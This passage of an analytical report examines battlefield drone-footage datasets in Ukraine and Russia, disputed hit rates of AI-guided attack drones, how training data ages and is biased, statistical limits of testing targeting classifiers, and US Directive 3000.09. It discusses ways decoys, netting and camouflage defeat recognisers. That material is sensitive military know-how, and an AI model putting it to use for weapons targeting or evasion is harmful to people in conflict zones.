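In March 2026, the Ukrainian government adopted rules that let Ukrainian and foreign companies train models on this data inside a secure environment, without direct access to the databases. Companies cannot download the images. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Ukraine also removes identifying information and delays releasing the data to protect people who are still fighting.

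These rules are reasonable, because footage can reveal where a unit is and how it fights. But a company that later suspects that its model relies on a shortcut, such as tracks in the mud, has to return to the platform to check. The delay also means that outside developers train on older examples than the Avengers team does, though public accounts do not give the length of the delay.

Germany agreed in April 2026 to a partnership that gives it battlefield data from DELTA and other Ukrainian systems. Britain signed an agreement on 24 August and became the first foreign country to use Avengers Labs itself (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it, especially drones that work without reliable communications or satellite navigation.

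One of the first British projects uses Ukrainian data to help turn fibre-optic cables into sensors, and another develops low-power chips for drones, according to Janes. Britain expects to use the first technology from these projects to protect a base at home from protesters and people gathering intelligence. People behave very differently around a British base than at the front, so the developers will probably need a good deal of local data as well.

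Russia has announced a similar service. *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, quotes the defence ministry as saying in October that developers can now train models on processed combat video from several types of drone. The ministry said more than 40 organisations had joined, but gave no number of images and no accuracy figures. Such a service is plausible, since Russian drones have also filmed years of fighting, but nobody outside Russia has confirmed how good it is.

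### What the 70% figure counts

In August 2026, the Ukrainian ministry stated that its detection system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time, by day and night (*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). In 2025, the ministry had said that the system detected about 70% of enemy equipment in video streams and took 2.2 seconds to detect an object, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. The ministry may have repeated the old figure, or the models may have improved while Russian forces got better at hiding.

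The figure measures recall, so it doesn't include false alarms. If the software raised even one false alarm per stream, operators would have to dismiss 100,000 a month.

Nobody has a complete list of the enemy vehicles in the video either, so "all enemy targets" probably means the ones people managed to label. Suppose half the vehicles in some footage are exposed and half are well hidden. People label 90% of the exposed vehicles and 20% of the hidden ones, and the software finds 80% of the exposed vehicles and 30% of the hidden ones.

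| | Labelled vehicles | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are hidden | 18% | 50% |
| Share that the software finds | 71% | 55% |

These rates are hypothetical, but any test that relies on human labels tends to overstate recall, because vehicles that people miss are often hard for software to detect too. The ministry's figure also leaves out every vehicle that no drone filmed.

CSIS reports a false-positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound, but does not report what share of drones the network misses.

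### Hit rates with automatic guidance

Most of Ukraine's attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a live video link and crashes into the target. Russian jammers often cut the link within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot selects the target from outside that zone and flips a switch, and the drone's computer steers the rest of the way without the link. The study by CSIS gives these success rates:

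| Type of mission | Missions that succeed |
|---|---|
| Most small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| Drones without autonomous navigation | 10–20% |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% |

Success here means hitting any part of the target. Soldiers speak of a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone may hit a tank but miss the thin armour it would need to strike to destroy it.

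The study also reports that a unit can now use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If each drone succeeds with probability p, a unit needs an average of 1/p drones per hit, which is 1.3 drones at 75% and eight or nine at 11% to 13%. The two sets of figures therefore agree, but both come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, so the agreement shows only that the account is consistent.

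Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is no more rigorous. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module that costs about $70. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports preliminary data from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with the module. But the brigade may have given the modules to its better pilots or used them on easier targets. A convincing trial would assign guided and unguided drones to missions at random and count every launch, including drones that crash before reaching the target area.

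A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and followed vehicles badly over uneven ground. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, reports that automatic guidance has since become common, first on FPV drones from 2025 and then on longer-range drones in 2026. Its wide adoption by units under fire suggests that it helps, but how much is uncertain.

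These hit rates are weak evidence about training data, because the pilot usually chooses the target. The software then has to follow that object from frame to frame, which it can do without identifying it as a tank or a tractor. A new cage on a tank's roof would matter little for this task, but it would matter more for software that finds targets by itself, such as ZIR, a Ukrainian system that CSIS describes as trained on open-source data. ZIR can detect infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks from about a kilometre away.

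Russia may have withdrawn an early system of this kind. In late 2023, videos from operators of its Lancet attack drone often showed a moving box around the target and the words "target locked". In February 2024, according to Breaking Defense, the journalist David Hambling noticed that both had disappeared from recent videos. It is unclear from the videos whether the box ever guided the drone or only helped the operator, or why it disappeared.

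### How fast the data ages

The road-camera models were no longer useful because Russian vehicles, though they looked the same, had stopped driving past the cameras. Both armies also use inflatable tanks, false artillery and advanced camouflage to deceive the enemy. CSIS reports that these cause mistakes by recognition software as well as by people, but also that AI can detect disguises that people miss. Both claims may be true, for different models and decoys, but the study gives no error rates for either.

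Decoys can also spoil the training data. If the people labelling a video mistake an inflatable tank for a real one, the model learns to report inflatable tanks as real, and a test that uses the same labels will count this as correct.

Russian crews have also fitted cages to their tanks and laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers. These cover parts of the outline that a recogniser might use, so they could well reduce its accuracy, though there seem to be no public measurements of the effect. The anti-drone nets in the Avengers test images suggest that Ukrainian developers take such additions seriously.

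Developers respond by retraining their models on recent footage. CSIS describes this retraining as frequent and continuous but says how long it takes only in the case of Zvook. When a new drone or missile appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of its sound, and then updates every station remotely. Sound data is probably easier to collect than most, because drones that Russia launches in large numbers fly past many microphones and cannot easily hide their engine noise. A week might yield few usable images of a rare vehicle under a net.

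Drone designs in Ukraine change every six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub, a website about defence against drones. If each new design completely replaced the last, the time a developer took to collect examples and update a model would determine how much of the time the model was working without training on the current design.

| Time to update the model | Share of the time the current design is missing |
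|---|---|
| 1 week | 17% |
| 3 weeks | 50% |
| 6 weeks or more | 100% |

This calculation is pessimistic because old designs stay in use for a while and many changes, such as a new radio, do not alter a drone's appearance. But it shows why a delay that matters little for a model that recognizes tanks could leave one that recognizes drones permanently out of date. For foreign partners, the delay includes the wait for the data to be released as well as their own development time.

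### Western drones at the front

Several Western drones performed badly when they first reached Ukraine, sometimes far worse than they had in tests. Most of the problems were not recognition errors, but some had the same cause: the makers had prepared for different conditions.

The American company Skydio built its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, written for wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemies did little jamming. The X2's radio therefore used fixed frequencies. In Ukraine, Russian jammers cut its communications and reduced its range. Skydio told CSIS that it had warned of this weakness. Its staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement, the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. The company has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

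The best-documented case is the HX-2, an AI-equipped attack drone from the German company Helsing. A Politico article, reprinted by ECCI as *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), cites internal German defence ministry information that the HX-2 reached its target in five of 14 deployments in Ukraine. Helsing (2026) maintains that the drone had scored at or near 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Later results vary widely.

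| Setting | Result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya | At or near 100% | The maker |
| German tests, 2025 | Over 90% | Head of the German armed forces |
| Ukraine, reported in early 2026 | 5 of 14 (36%) | German defence ministry information |
| Exercise in Lithuania, May 2026 | 15 of 17 (88%) | A news report |
| Ukraine's 59th Brigade | About 80% of drones launched | Soldiers, in a state-owned outlet's video |
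| Trial in Portugal, autumn 2026 | 100% | The maker |

The 2025 German figure comes from Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. The Lithuanian figure comes from RazomUA's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*, and the 59th Brigade's figure is from DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*.

Helsing replied that 14 deployments were too few for reliable conclusions and that lower hit rates in combat are not unusual. The first point is partly right, because five hits in 14 are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%. But they are hardly compatible with the test results. If the true rate had been 90%, the chance of five or fewer hits would have been about one in a million. That calculation assumes the flights were independent, but a fault in one batch of drones could have ruined several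 of them.

Most of the failures had technical causes, such as unstable video and limited ability to pick out targets, rather than Russian countermeasures. In a separate front-line test, mechanical trouble with the catapult meant that only 25% of the drones took off, according to Bloomberg's sources in Militarnyi's *WELT*. Some of the drones also lacked the AI parts for navigation and for finding and following targets, according to a German military presentation that Bloomberg saw and The Defense Post describes. If the presentation was right, flights by those drones could not test the AI. Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and rejected the findings.

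In 2026, DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* followed a crew operating HX-2 drones near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. The crew had chosen the day based on the forecast for wind, rain and cloud. The motor failed at the first attempt. When the drone did take off, clouds made navigation difficult, so the crew gave up. On the next deployment, in better weather, an HX-2 hit a truck. The commander said that the drone could find targets by itself but could not tell whether one had already been destroyed. Project Maven's models had the same weakness with wrecked tanks in 2022.

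The crew has a support chat with the manufacturer, whose staff visit to investigate faults. The unit's senior sergeant told DW that Helsing's earlier HF-1 also did poorly at first, but hit more than 50% of its targets in the area after the company acted on feedback. Helsing did not answer DW's question about the HX-2's current hit rate.

An industry source claimed in Rozouvan's *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (2026) that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions by October 2026. That would be enough to measure a hit rate, but the source gave none. Helsing said the trial in Portugal included moving targets and complete jamming of satellite navigation, so it reproduced at least one of the conditions in Ukraine. In November, the HX-2 and a rival, the Virtus, passed live-fire trials in Germany. The procurement office did not disclose the number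 of shots or the success rates, according to Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026).

Hit rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. The 59th Brigade's figure covers only drones that took off. If half the drones failed to launch and 80% of the rest hit their targets, only 40% of the drones that crews set up would hit one.

Soldiers from Ukraine's security service found that Altius attack drones, made by the American company Anduril, crashed and missed their targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Two Altius drones then crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida in November 2025. Anduril told Reuters that such failures were "isolated examples". The public accounts do not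 link the failures to gaps in training data, and the drones may simply be unreliable, since they also crashed in the US tests.

### What the footage leaves out

Ukraine's collection over-represents the conditions in which drones fly well and send back clear video. Crews prefer good weather, as the crew near Pokrovsk did, so the data probably contains too little footage of fog, rain and low cloud. Jammers protect the most valuable equipment, and a drone that loses its link near them may send back nothing. The collection may therefore contain a lot of footage of trucks on open roads but few close views of the air-defence systems that an army most wants to find.

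DELTA's streaming service gives priority to streams that show fighting or many moving vehicles. This is a sensible use of analysts' time, but it makes a well-hidden vehicle in a quiet field less likely to get a label. Models also need images of empty fields, hedges and abandoned farm machinery to learn what to ignore.

Some footage has probably also been lost, including video from drone pilots' stations, which would show the last seconds before an impact. Vasankari found that this video was going unused. Russia's new service does include FPV footage, if its defence ministry's description is accurate.

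Developers can correct part of this bias. The labelling rules record details such as season, so developers can find the rare winter images and give them more weight in training. Weighting cannot help where there are no images, and if a few images are weighted heavily, the model may learn the quirks of those scenes.

### Using the data in another war

Data from Ukraine should be most useful against the same army in a similar place. Germany plans to equip its armoured brigade in Lithuania with attack drones from 2027, and Russian forces fighting there would probably use many of the vehicles that Ukraine has filmed, on similar fields and in similar winters. The data would cover less of what a system would encounter elsewhere.

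| Possible use | What the data already covers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Russian attack on a NATO country | Russian vehicles and drones, similar land and seasons | Equipment that Russia has held back or builds later |
| Shahed-type drones in other regions | The drones' shape and heat | Other skies, deserts and coasts |
| War against Chinese land forces | Small, blurred vehicles seen from drones | Chinese vehicles, different terrain |
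| War at sea | Very little | Ships, waves and spray |

A change of terrain alone can greatly reduce a model's performance, as it did in the radar experiments. Models that use drone video may be less affected, but a war over Taiwan would also involve different vehicles and sensors. CSIS lists extending AI-enabled autonomy to sea and ground vehicles as a major challenge that Ukraine itself still faces, and Maven has had trouble at sea too.

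The footage could still help indirectly. A model that has learned from Ukrainian video how vehicles look from a moving drone, half hidden by trees or smoke, might need relatively few photographs of a Chinese vehicle to recognise it. The Dutch experiments with small sets of photographs make this plausible, though they started from a model trained on ordinary images. An army could test this now by training a model on Ukrainian footage and trying it on the army's own vehicles in Asia, some under local camouflage.

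Ukraine's working methods may be more useful to other armies than its images. Common labelling rules, remote updates and direct contact between crews and developers would help in any war. They take time to set up, and Ukraine did much of this after the invasion began. Another army could have them ready beforehand, but it would still start the war without combat footage of its enemy and would have to rely on older models until new images arrived.

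Ukraine's advantage also depends on continued fighting. After a ceasefire, its drones would film far fewer Russian vehicles, while Russia could repaint, rebuild and replace them out of sight, so the existing images would gradually become outdated. Russia may have kept some wartime reserve modes secret throughout the war.

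## What a test can show about conditions it did not include

Even an army with as much combat footage as Ukraine's must decide whether to trust its systems in conditions nobody has recorded. Testers can measure how often a system fails in conditions like those of the test. If they keep some kinds of data out of training, they can also learn how the system handles similar surprises. But they cannot measure how often it will fail against a weapon or tactic the enemy has kept hidden.

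### How much a run of clean trials proves

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the short version, 3/n, to surgeons whose operations had so far caused no complications. This approximation works well for more than 30 trials. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. A single failure in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

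Ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of trials. During 30 days of the Iraq war in 2003, the Patriot missile system destroyed about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 coalition flights. To show by trials alone that a new version did better, the US Army would need about 60,000 flights without a mistaken engagement, which is more than the coalition flew in those 30 days.

The trials also have to be independent, and military trials often are not. A team might reach 300 trials by photographing ten vehicles 30 times each. If the system gets either all the photographs of a vehicle right or all of them wrong, the team has only ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26% instead of 1%. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents, which work through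 a task in many steps and choose their own tools. An early variation carries over into later steps, and these correlated errors can make a test look more precise than it is.

### When some encounters are new

The 3/n rule assumes that a system will meet the same mixture of conditions in use as in the trials. Shaya's radar experiment shows how much this matters. The model identified 96.8% of vehicles in familiar scenes and 22.8% in new ones. If a share q of its encounters are in new scenes, its overall accuracy is:

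(1 − q) × 96.8% + q × 22.8%

| Share of encounters in new scenes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 89.4% |
| 30% | 74.6% |
| 50% | 59.8% |
| 100% | 22.8% |

For the model to stay above 90%, no more than 9% of its encounters could involve new scenes. These figures are probably a little too high, because Shaya used the same familiar-scene images to choose the best version of the model.

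Testing on more images from familiar scenes would make the 96.8% figure more precise, but it would not measure accuracy in new scenes or how often they will occur. Nobody knows that frequency before a war, and it depends partly on the enemy, who will park vehicles in woodland if they discover that the recogniser fails there.

The same arithmetic weakens the result of 300 clean trials, which put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate only in the conditions tested. If 10% of encounters will be in new conditions about which testers know nothing, the failure rate in those encounters could be as high as 100%. The upper limit for all encounters is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. More trials in the old conditions could not bring this limit below 10%.

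### A limit on the error in use

Learning theory offers a more general limit. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for models that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a tank:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the model, S is the set of conditions in the test and T is the set of conditions in use. The first term on the right is the model's error in test conditions, which testers can measure. The full version also has a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

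The second term depends on d, a distance between the two sets of conditions. It is defined using every pair of models that the developers' method could have produced. Each pair has two disagreement rates, one in S and one in T, and the largest difference between a pair's two rates is half of d. If one pair disagrees on 5% of test images and 45% of battlefield images, and no pair shows a bigger difference, half of d is 40 percentage points.

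The last term, λ, is the lowest total any single model could get by adding its error in the test to its error in use. If the model with the lowest total is wrong 2% of the time in the test and 4% in battle, λ is 6%. If the model being tested has a test error of 3%, the limit on its error in battle is 3 + 40 + 6 = 49%, barely better than tossing a coin. Its true error might be much lower, but the test would not guarantee that.

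The proof compares the model with that best model, h*. The model's error in battle can't exceed h*'s error in battle plus the rate at which the two disagree there. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement in the test, by the definition of d. They can disagree in the test only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their test errors. Combining these bounds gives the formula.

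Estimating d requires images from the battlefield, but they don't need labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate this kind of distance by training another classifier to tell test images from field images. If this classifier does no better than chance, the distance is close to zero. If it never makes a mistake, the distance is at its maximum of 2, and the formula puts no limit on the error. Before a war, an army can collect images of the likely terrain, but not of the enemy's vehicles as they will look in battle.

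Estimating λ is harder because it also requires labels. Ben-David and colleagues expect the correct labels to differ little between the two sets of conditions in practice. That is reasonable for their main example, customer reviews of different products, but an enemy can deliberately change what an image means. If an army starts moving ammunition in civilian lorries, no single model can be right about the same lorry in both peace and war. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that bringing the two sets of images closer together may not help if no model does well on both.

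*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, proves that no learner, however it is trained, can guarantee a low error where the training data contain no information. For example, two possible wars might look the same in all the peacetime data, but the shapes under a new kind of netting are missile launchers in one and decoys in the other. A model trained before the war has to treat the netting the same way in both, so it will do badly in at least one.

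For large networks, the formula is little use for forecasting even with good data, because a flexible enough method can produce two models whose disagreement reflects almost any difference between two sets of images. It is more useful as a list of what testers would need to know.

### Leaving out whole conditions

Developers often split their images at random into a training set and a test set. In radar data, images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of training images in the test set. A better test leaves every image of some vehicle type, viewing angle or place out of training, then tests the model on those images. The radar studies did this and found drops in performance that a random split had hidden.

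The result depends heavily on what testers leave out. In Shaya's partial-library experiment, accuracy on vehicle types with no images near the test angle ranged from 18.5% to 40.5% with a gap of 30 degrees, mostly depending on which ten types were missing. With a gap of 45 degrees, it ranged from 2.7% to 13.1%. A developer who left out a convenient group could therefore report more than twice the accuracy of another who used the same model and data. Testers should rotate the group they leave out and report the worst result along with the average.

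Rotating which conditions are left out of training can also show which ones matter. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025), a Pentagon-funded paper, describes a trial with satellite images of aircraft. For each condition, researchers trained a new model without certain examples, keeping the training set the same size, and compared its results on the missing examples with its results on familiar ones. Image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the satellite's steepest sideways viewing angle affected neither.

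The effect of season may be a fluke. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) put the chance of seeing such a difference without a real effect at about 4% in their presentation *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, but they made 15 comparisons, so one such difference could easily appear by chance. The lack of an effect from viewing angle shouldn't be applied to radar, where angle matters a great deal, so each kind of sensor needs its own trial.

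A good score on conditions left out of training is evidence that a system can handle surprises of about that kind and size. An enemy may create a larger surprise, or one of a kind that was in nobody's data. The evidence also weakens once developers adjust the model to do well on the left-out conditions, because those conditions are then no longer a surprise.

### Counting combinations of conditions

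A data set can include every condition and still lack important combinations of them. Suppose its only three images show a tank in a desert in summer, a truck in a forest in summer and a tank in a forest in winter. Both vehicles, both landscapes and both seasons appear, but three of the 12 possible pairs of conditions are missing: a truck in a desert, a truck in winter and a desert in winter. The data set therefore covers 75% of the pairs.

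To compare two data sets, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure of the combinations in one that are absent from the other:

missing share = combinations in use but not in training / all combinations in use

In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues describe a test in which models had to decide whether satellite images of California showed an aircraft. A model trained on images from the south of the state lost accuracy in the north, but one trained in the north did as well in the south. They note that this looks odd, since the southern model had learned from 21,151 images and the northern model from only 10,849. Coverage may explain the result. The northern images contained 98% of the pairs of conditions found in the south, while the southern images contained only 88% of those found in the north.

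One pair of regions is weak evidence, but Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) reported a more detailed experiment in an earlier paper with the same title as the presentation. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features, including how dark it was and whether the digit had a closed loop. They then separated the images whose pairs of feature values had all appeared in training from those with at least one new pair.

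| Rotation | Share of pairs missing from training | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, no new pairs | Accuracy, at least one new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7% | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 10% | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 7% | 27% | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 9% | 17% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did much worse on images with a new pair. Coverage can therefore help testers find difficult cases without access to a model's internals, which its maker may keep secret. It can also guide data collection. Lanus and Freeman report that adding a few images chosen to fill the gaps improved a model more than adding the same number chosen at random.

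High coverage does not guarantee accuracy, though. The share of missing pairs was 7% at both 15 and 60 degrees, but accuracy fell from 95% to 27%. At 60 degrees, accuracy was low even on images with no new pairs. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs absent from the rotated images, rose steadily as accuracy fell, but only because Cody and colleagues had included a feature that was sensitive to rotation. In early trials without that feature, they found no link between coverage and error. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) likewise notes that the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on the data set.

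Testers have to name the right conditions before they can count them. They can list snow, dusk and forest, but not a feature of a weapon they have never seen.

### Looking for shortcuts and weak points

Training a network on images with the object blanked out, as Shaya did with radar images, shows whether the background alone contains enough information to classify them. The check needs only two extra training runs, one without the object and one without the background. But the success of a network trained only on backgrounds does not prove that the original network relied on them. To test that, testers have to alter the images they give to the finished model. Shaya cites a trial by Belloni and colleagues in which removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as far as removing the vehicle did (27%).

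Some of that drop may have come from the blank areas, which were not in the classifier's training data. Neither check would reveal a shortcut based on the vehicle itself, such as relying on a fuel barrel that happened to be on every T-72 in that data.

A red team, a group that plays the enemy, can search more widely for failures. It can paint vehicles, cover them with nets, build decoys or add misleading signals, and see what the system reports. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, recommends this kind of research into what an enemy could do with camouflage and concealment without breaking into American computers. This priority is sensible because many attacks in the academic literature require full access to the model, which an enemy would struggle to get.

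A successful attack by a red team proves that the system has a weakness, which the developers can then fix, as Heron did with its dogfighting agents. Failing to find a weakness does much less to show that none exists, because the enemy may have more time and other ideas, and the red team may share its own army's assumptions about how the enemy fights.

Fixing the weaknesses a red team finds does not make a model safe from new kinds of attack. The National Academies found that existing defences work only against known attacks, and that making a model more resistant often seems to reduce its ordinary performance. They based this on research with standard data sets, which they considered inadequate for simulating attacks in real operations, so the size of either problem in the field is unknown.

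### Testing the alarm for unfamiliar inputs

A system that could detect conditions it was not trained on would need less of this testing. The National Academies say that AI models cannot do this robustly. But an imperfect warning can be useful, and testers can measure how often it is wrong.

A test of an alarm for unfamiliar inputs should use kinds of input that played no part in the alarm's design. If engineers set the alarm's threshold using pictures of fishing boats, its success at flagging other fishing boats is little evidence that it will flag a new tank. The trial of radio signals described earlier partly met this standard, because researchers left two types of signal out of the network's training. The network flagged at least 94% of the signals of each type.

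For a claim about new families in general, however, the number of trials is the number of families, however many signals each contains. The exact form of the 3/n rule gives these limits for an alarm that works on every family in the test:

| Families in the test, all caught | Upper limit on the share of families missed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |

Few armies could assemble 60 truly different families of enemy equipment for a test. Even if one did, the limit would hold only if the enemy's next weapon were like a random draw from the same collection. A disguised weapon is not like a random draw, because its makers chose it for its resemblance to something familiar.

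### Keeping a system to tested conditions

Commanders can also limit a system to the conditions in which it has passed its tests. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that the evidence for AI agents in command systems does not support broad safety claims, but could support narrower claims about a defined mission as methods mature. Their review does not cover ordinary classifiers, but the same approach suits them even better because their inputs are simpler to describe.

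Lanus, Lee and Freeman give the example of a model trained in the desert that an army wants to use in the Arctic. Software would compare the two sets of conditions and recommend that the army use the model, choose another, or collect more data and put a person in charge wherever there are gaps.

Such a limit can help a great deal even if the software enforces it imperfectly. Suppose 30% of the radar model's encounters are in new scenes, and a check sends analysts 80% of those and 5% of the familiar ones. The model handles the remaining 73% or so of cases and is correct in about 91% of them, compared with 75% if it handled every case. The rates for the check are invented, and the calculation assumes that the new scenes the check misses are no harder than the ones it catches.

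Limiting a system to the conditions it was tested in works best when the system can record those conditions, such as place, season and viewing angle. Even then, a new weapon may appear in a place and season that the test covered. Commanders under pressure may also drop a limit, as the US Army did in 1991 when it let Patriot crews use automatic mode.

### Monitoring and retesting

Once a system is in use, every encounter is a possible test. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that developers mostly test before deployment, against changes they have thought of in advance, and proposes testing against the changes that actually appear. This is the only approach discussed here that uses data from the real enemy, but it starts only after the first encounter.

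Monitoring can detect a large drop in accuracy quickly if somebody finds out the right answers. Suppose analysts check 20 of the radar model's answers and raise the alarm if three or more are wrong. If the model were still 96.8% accurate, they would raise a false alarm about 2.5% of the time. If new scenes had cut its accuracy to 75%, they would detect the drop more than 90% of the time. But in war the right answers may take days to arrive or never arrive, especially when a strike has destroyed the evidence. Slow changes, such as dirt building up on a sensor, are also harder to notice than sudden ones.

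The usual response to a drop in performance is to retrain the model on new examples. Retraining can change any of the model's parameters, so test results for the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. In Shaya's partial-library experiment, adding steep-angle images of 30 vehicle types made the model worse at recognising the other ten. A tester who checked only the 30 types would have seen a large improvement and approved the update.

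Each new version therefore needs the old tests as well as new ones. For a model updated weekly, 300 trials per version would come to 15,600 a year. That is easy with recorded images, which a computer can process in minutes, but impossible with live flights. However, recorded tests lose value as developers see the scores and adjust their models in response, so testers need a steady supply of new images that they keep out of training, although developers would like to train on them. Commercial firms often give a new version to a few users first and compare it with the old one, and an army could do the same with a few units.

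Some systems change without retraining. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea and hands it from one watch officer to the next. The agent stores its own guesses along with observations, and what it stores affects what it does later. Since the software version stays the same, nothing prompts a new test. Richard and colleagues suggest giving test results an expiry date and naming a person responsible for renewing them. They have not measured how fast such a system drifts, so any date would be a guess at first.

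### Human crews also go to war untested

Armies have always sent people to fight in conditions they had never experienced, without asking for proof that a new crew would recognise a secret weapon. If neither soldiers nor software can know in advance how an enemy will surprise them, it would be unreasonable to hold software to a standard that no soldier could meet.

People and models fail differently. An officer can tell a crew in one sentence that the enemy has started putting cages on its tanks, whereas a classifier may need new images and another round of tests. A soldier can also report seeing something strange, while a closed-set classifier must assign it to one of the classes it was trained on.

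Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 crews each have an independent 20% chance of misidentifying a new vehicle. About 20 will get it wrong, and almost certainly fewer than 35. If 100 drones carry the same model, and there is a 20% chance that it misidentifies the vehicle, the average number of errors is still 20, but all 100 drones may be wrong at once. The difference is smaller in practice, because crews share training and doctrine, as Patriot's did, and drones see the vehicle from different sides. A software update can also correct every drone much faster than 100 crews can be retrained.

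The objection therefore justifies comparing people with machines, but not skipping the tests. Testers could show crews and models the same left-out vehicles and places, give both the same time, and record how often each is wrong and how often each flags its answer as uncertain. A model that gets 23% right in new scenes might still be worth using if analysts get 15%, but not if they get 70%.

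## US rules for testing military AI

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the armed forces to test AI-enabled weapons against an enemy who adapts, and under a 2024 manual, testers should include unfamiliar data that developers have not seen. But the directive sets no minimum accuracy and probably doesn't cover software that only proposes targets. The manual doesn't cover the types of AI used in fighter agents and language models. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive as part of a push to adopt military AI faster.

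### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, from 2023, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track them and home in on them by itself.

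Both must go through realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that they will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed or predicted. The directive lists jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure. A recogniser that mistakes a new kind of netting for a tank has therefore failed, even if its software runs as written.

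Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Washington think tank CNAS, pointed out that the new text replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which he called a softer requirement (CNAS, 2023). The directive's section on testing still uses "ensure". The softer wording is more realistic, because no number of trials can ensure good performance against an unknown weapon. But the directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It doesn't specify those levels, so it is unclear whether Patriot's error rate in Iraq would be acceptable.

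The directive covers distribution shift without using the term. Before the armed forces field a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that a monitoring regime will identify "changes in operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. Tests must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

After later changes to a system, testers must check that "critical safety features have not been degraded". This check alone could miss the kind of damage that extra training images did in Shaya's radar experiment, because getting worse at recognising a few vehicles might not affect any safety feature. The directive also requires "appropriate" testing of each change, but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate.

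Commanders must use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and certification. This rule should keep a recogniser that has passed only desert tests out of the Arctic, provided the records clearly state the test conditions.

### Which weapons need senior approval

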